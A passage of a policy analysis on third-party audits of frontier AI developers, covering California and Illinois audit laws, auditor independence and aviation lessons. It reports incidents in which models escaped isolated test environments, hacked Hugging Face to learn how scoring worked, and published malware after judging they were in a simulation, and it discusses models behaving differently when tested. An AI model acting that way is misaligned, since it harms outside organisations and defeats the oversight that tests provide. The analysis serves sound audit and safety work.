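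*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing quickly. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can check the companies' claims. The report also argues that California needs to strengthen its system of outside assessment. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has since joined OpenAI.

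SB 813 is California's attempt to build that system. Under its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must decide who qualifies as an "independent verification organization" and when to suspend one. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A designated organisation may charge market rates to the company it assesses, but its fees can't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard will be relevant evidence, though it won't settle the case. This gives developers some reason to volunteer for an audit.

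AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a business or employment relationship would probably impair its independence. The public can report misconduct, and an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its place on the registry. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit, but the summary of the final law includes only the ban during the audit.

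The states' timetables are poorly aligned. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, when California's criteria for auditors will be new at best and its registry may not yet exist. Virginia is further behind. Its HB 797 only directs a state commission to study licensing auditors and recommend legislation (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

Federal law imposes no equivalent duty. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

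### The argument over private auditors

The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones, wants AI auditors to work like accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a company's accounts. The group's example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. Brundage and colleagues add that using private auditors would avoid the need to rely on companies "grading their own homework" or on governments having all the necessary expertise. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office presents SB 813, which he wrote, as a voluntary and flexible framework that would keep assessors independent of the companies they assess.

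The Enron scandal destroyed Arthur Andersen, which shows that auditors have reason to protect their reputations, but the fear of such a scandal had not stopped the firm from approving Enron's accounts. Concern for reputation may also restrain AI safety auditors less than financial auditors. False accounts tend to come to light when a company runs out of money, while a weak safeguard against a rare catastrophe may go unnoticed for years, along with the poor audit that approved it.

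BSA, a trade association of software companies, opposed SB 813 for a different reason. In an August 2026 letter, it called a state-specific framework for these organisations "premature", though it welcomed amendments that removed a proposed state commission and clarified that audits would be optional. BSA's members include companies that might have to pay for audits, but the objection has some merit, because a state that licenses auditors before anyone knows which methods work may license poor ones. Waiting is also risky, since Illinois will need auditors in 2028 whether or not the standards are ready.

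The most serious objection concerns payment. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors, especially small ones, may be too generous because they want to keep large clients. The market is likely to be small. If each of the 12 companies with a framework in 2025 bought one level 2 audit a year at $1 million, the total would be $12 million. The big accounting firms might not enter it, and a specialist with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

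Illinois and California both ban audit fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still choose a more lenient auditor the next year. Licensing auditors may not solve this. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors whom the plants chose and paid often falsely reported that plants had passed, even though they could lose their licences for it.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want a body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor. Illinois allows the company to pay, so an auditor paid that way could not reach level 3, however much access it had.

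Several of the people making these proposals could profit from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors who work for UL Solutions, which sells safety testing and certification, the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance and certification for AI products, and METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models. Another works for Fathom, which *SB 813* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026) names as the source of the California bill. Their involvement is natural because people who do this work know most about it, but the chance that they could profit is a good reason to get advice on fees and independence from people who don't sell audits.

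Developers could change who pays without a new law. Under Section 10 of the Illinois act, a developer "may" compensate its auditor but is not required to. Several developers could pay into a common fund, let an outside body assign each of them an auditor, and formally retain the auditor assigned to them.

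## Which lessons from aviation hold for AI developers

AI researchers borrowed from aviation years before any state required an audit of an AI developer. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way for companies to audit their own AI systems before launch, using checklists, traceability and failure analysis from aerospace engineering. Later writers added lessons about independence and near misses. The evidence on audits supports some of these lessons better than others.

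### Tools from aerospace engineering

Checklists remind designers of questions they might otherwise skip. Raji and colleagues recommend asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk, because yes-or-no questions encourage box-ticking. This is sensible, but engineers may not follow even a good checklist. The pilots at Bedford had one and almost never completed the step that would have saved them. An auditor of an AI developer therefore needs both the completed form and test logs showing that engineers did what the checklist asked.

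Traceability means being able to follow each requirement from its source to the part of the design that meets it. The missing removal record for the Alaska Airlines door plug shows why this matters. At an AI company, an auditor can trace a release decision from the safety framework through the test results to the person who approved it. Tracing a model's behaviour is much harder. Raji and colleagues note that it is often difficult to find out where a large dataset came from, or to interpret a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

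In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways a design could fail and work out how to prevent each failure or limit the damage, all before anyone uses the design. Longford's gas plant 1 had never had a similar study. But people can also do an analysis and reach the wrong conclusion, as the NRC and the nuclear industry did about corrosion years before Davis-Besse. An auditor should ask what assumptions each conclusion depends on and whether anyone has test results that contradict it.

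### Independence and expertise

Brundage and colleagues draw their main lesson about independence from Boeing, whose employees granted approvals on the FAA's behalf. They report that Boeing certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. These figures don't measure how many approvals the pressure changed, but they are reason enough not to rely on a developer's staff to audit it. The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence because it changed how plants got their auditors and measured the effect on the auditors' honesty.

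Auditors need expertise as well as independence. The FAA was independent of Boeing but did not fully understand the 737 MAX's new software. Brundage and colleagues warn that independent auditors who lack expertise can become "rubber stamps". They doubt that governments can match private salaries, so they prefer private auditors under public oversight.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes in high-risk industries, including aircraft certification. Public bodies did more of the auditing where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to verify. Stein and colleagues think advanced AI fits this description. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings, while private firms do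 most audits of governance and security. Public bodies in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this work.

Stein and colleagues describe who does the auditing but acknowledge that they do not measure whether it works. Aviation is also an awkward example of public auditing. They describe public bodies as heavily involved at every step, yet the FAA had delegated much of the work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. Accidents can also happen when public bodies do the testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

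The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed could at least talk to staff every day. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he also expects auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays to find it hard to criticise their new friends. At Davis-Besse, the senior resident inspector trusted a programme he had reviewed favourably the year before. Replacing embedded evaluators every few years would reduce this risk, though each newcomer would have to learn how the company works.

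### Test environments that were not isolated

Brundage and colleagues also take the lesson from safety engineering that near misses are often early signs of worse accidents. AI developers had several serious incidents in 2026, all during tests of how well their models could hack into computer systems. Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests to learn what a model can really do, so they depend on isolating the test from the internet.

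Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests run with an outside partner, Irregular. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers the July attack on Hugging Face.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the company believed | The test machines had no internet access | Controls that it had tested kept the models off the internet |
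| What was true | The partner's machines had live access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies | Models found unknown flaws in the controls and got round them |
| Outside organisations affected | Three | Hugging Face and at least one other |
| Who discovered it | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its own models |
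| Delay | About three months from the earliest incident | About eight weeks from the first sign of disallowed access |

In Anthropic's case, work as documented differed from work as done without anyone having to lie. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, and neither company knew this was wrong. An auditor who read the instructions and interviewed staff at both companies would have got the same wrong answer from both sources. The auditor would have found the mistake by trying to open an outside website from one of the machines.

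Reading a sample of the test records would probably not have exposed it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. An auditor who picked 300 runs at random would have had this chance of including at least one of the six:

1 − (1 − 6 ÷ 141,006)³⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3%.

To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to read about 55,000. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

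Anthropic stresses that it found the incidents through a proactive review. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress object that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. The objection is fair, because the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything either. But Anthropic identified all three incidents by the day after the review began, so its records were good enough to find them, but it had not examined them closely enough before.

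The OpenAI incident would have been harder for an auditor to prevent. The company had tested its controls, and an auditor who simply tried to open a website might well have been blocked. But an internal team had already seen a model getting disallowed internet access in late May. When related activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling the response did not know how significant the earlier observations were. They fixed the faults they knew about and the tests resumed. As at Davis-Besse, people in the organisation had information that nobody put together in time.

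OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the version it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after learning what the models had done.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found out that the intruders were its own models. OpenAI wrote in its first account that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did trace the activity to OpenAI's models, but Hugging Face had already found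 and stopped it on its own systems.

### Auditing one commitment

Suppose a developer's safety framework includes the sentence "Test environments have no unapproved internet access." The table shows how the four grades that aviation regulators use for safety management systems would apply to it.

| Grade | Evidence the auditor would need | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Present | A written rule, a list of every test environment, and a named person who approves exceptions | An environment missing from the list will probably go unchecked |
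| Suitable | The rule covers outside partners and indirect routes through shared services, and states who must check each one | Anthropic and its partner misunderstood each other, and OpenAI's models used an indirect route |
| Operating | Results of a connection test from inside each environment before use, network logs, and proof that monitoring was on | OpenAI had monitoring software but did not run it on these tests |
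| Effective | Skilled outsiders and capable models try to get out and fail, and staff quickly stop the test when the auditor stages a breach | OpenAI's models got past controls that the company had tested |

An auditor could establish in an afternoon whether a rule is "present". To judge whether it is "suitable", the auditor would have to read the contracts with test partners and understand how the developer's network is structured. For example, a rule that only forbids direct connections would not suit a network in which a shared internal service has its own connection.

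For "operating", the auditor should ask for a connection test of every environment. Suppose the developer has 200 environments and two have internet access by mistake. An auditor who checks 20 at random will miss both with probability

(180 ÷ 200) × (179 ÷ 199) ≈ 81%.

Airline auditors rely on samples because they cannot watch every pilot. An AI developer can produce better evidence in this case by automating a connection test and running it in every environment before each batch of tests. The auditor would still need to confirm that the list of environments is complete, for example by comparing it with invoices from test partners and records of computing use.

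"Effective" is the hardest grade to establish. If the auditor stages ten breaches and staff stop all ten in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for an airline's training records. The result also covers only breaches like those staged, and a more capable model may find a route that nobody thought to try.

The auditor should also look at what happens after an alert. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The auditor could check the times in the alert log and ask whether anyone has paused an expensive run under this rule and what their managers said afterwards.

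A developer could meet this commitment and still have a serious incident. The UK institute had deliberately given the model internet access for its test, so the access was approved. Preventing that incident would have required a further commitment, such as limiting which sites a model can reach and having a person watch what it does there. A compliance audit might not reveal that this further commitment was missing.

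### Rules without a long accident record

Many aviation rules exist because investigators found out why an aircraft crashed. AI developers set their danger thresholds mostly by judgement, and Krywko reports that no standard yet defines a rigorous AI audit. Complying with an AI safety framework is therefore weaker evidence of safety than complying with a rule that has prevented a known type of crash.

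The lack of a record to learn from is a real weakness, but aviation has also had to manage hazards without one. The 737 MAX's software, for example, had not caused a crash before 2018. Engineers deal with new hazards by analysing possible failures, testing, and studying minor incidents, and AI developers can do the same. Brundage and colleagues add a method from computer security, in which a company pays experts to attack its systems. If the experts get in, the defences are too weak, but a better-funded attacker might succeed even where the experts fail.

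AI developers are also starting to learn from their incidents. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, which should help developers notice similar behaviour in future models. Waiting to learn from the worst incidents, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, would be reckless, so developers will still have to rely on analysis and testing for those.

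### Products that change within weeks

An airline's registration under IOSA lasts two years, and its aircraft change little in that time. An AI developer may change a model, its filters or the tools it can use every few weeks. Suppose each week brings a 2% chance of a change that would alter the auditor's conclusion. After a year, the chance that the conclusion still holds is

0.98⁵² ≈ 35%.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions expire. Auditors would specify which model version, safety settings and uses each conclusion covers, and which changes require a new review. They would examine slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, and review training runs and releases as they happen. Software would monitor settings that can change at any time.

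This is the best remedy proposed so far, and aviation already has a version of it: an organisation must seek an amended approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. The difficulty is deciding which changes matter, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on this for AI. If every small update cancels the audit, companies will never have a valid one. If the company decides which updates are important, the auditor has to rely on its judgment, as the FAA relied on Boeing to say whether the MAX's new software mattered.

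The auditor should therefore write the list of changes in advance and have the company's systems report them automatically. For the commitment on internet access, the list could include a new test partner, any change to network settings, and a model that scores much higher than its predecessors on hacking tests.

### No agreed way to calculate an accident rate

Aviation safety statistics divide accidents by flights, and a flight means much the same thing to every airline. The rate still depends on what counts as an accident. Raji and colleagues cite one commercial airline accident per two million flights, which lies between IATA's recent rates for all accidents and for fatal ones.

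AI developers have no equivalent to aviation's standard accident rates. Anthropic's figures could give one harmful run in 23,500 or one incident in 47,000 runs, depending on whether four runs that affected the same organisation count separately or as one incident. Forlini reports that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which could count as one incident or 700. Test runs can also last minutes or days, and a model may do far more in a longer one.

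Without an agreed count of accidents, nobody can tell whether audited developers have fewer than others, or whether a developer is improving. The total amount of use matters too. Raji and colleagues warn that tiny probabilities add up in a complex system. If a developer halves the risk of each run but makes ten times as many runs, it should expect five times as many accidents.

Developers could partly address this problem by counting narrower events that they can all define in the same way, such as internet connections per 100,000 test runs that were supposed to be offline. They would also need to report how they looked for these connections, because a company that doesn't monitor its tests will find very few. Even an accurate count would be a poor guide to the risk of a rare catastrophe, just as Esso's low injury rate was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

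### Nobody with the powers of an accident investigator

After the Alaska Airlines accident, the NTSB could examine Boeing's records and interview its staff without Boeing's agreement on the scope. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study what its models had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

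The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms and limited the study to the week of the attack. According to METR's statement of scope, reproduced in *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face* by the Argentine engineering school FIE UNDEF, the study mostly covered 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned corrections. The researchers therefore could not examine why nobody acted on the signs in May or whether OpenAI's corrections would work, the questions an accident investigator would most want to answer.

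The study was still valuable. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. METR took no payment, and the report states that OpenAI made no unexplained redactions important to the study's conclusions. The researchers also corrected a common account of the attack. According to Forlini, they explained that the models already had answers to their test questions and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Few accident investigators get such a detailed record of what an operator was thinking, though a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect why it acted.

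METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. A company can grant this access voluntarily, but it has more reason to refuse if the findings would be embarrassing. A law could give a public investigator the right to this evidence after a serious incident. The incident reports that Illinois requires would help an investigator decide where to start.

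### Models that may behave differently when tested

An AI model may behave differently when an inspector is watching, whereas a fuel pump works the same way regardless. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to. Krywko writes that the effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people presented as employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models no longer do this.

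Pilots also behave differently when someone is watching, so airlines collect data from ordinary flights. Chiodo recommends similarly sampling an AI model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is testing it. Developers can do this on a far larger scale than airlines, subject to their users' privacy. Steinhardt objects that samples of ordinary use do not help to anticipate new problems. Both are right, because an auditor needs tests to see how a model responds to rare and dangerous requests, and records of ordinary use to check whether it behaved unusually well in the tests.

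A model that behaves more cautiously when it detects a test will look safer than it is, but a model may also mistake the real world for a test and do things it would otherwise refuse to do. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that publishing a piece of malicious software would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation and published the software, which ran on 15 real systems. An auditor can look for both problems by giving a model the same task several times, varying only the clues about whether the task is real, and comparing what it does.
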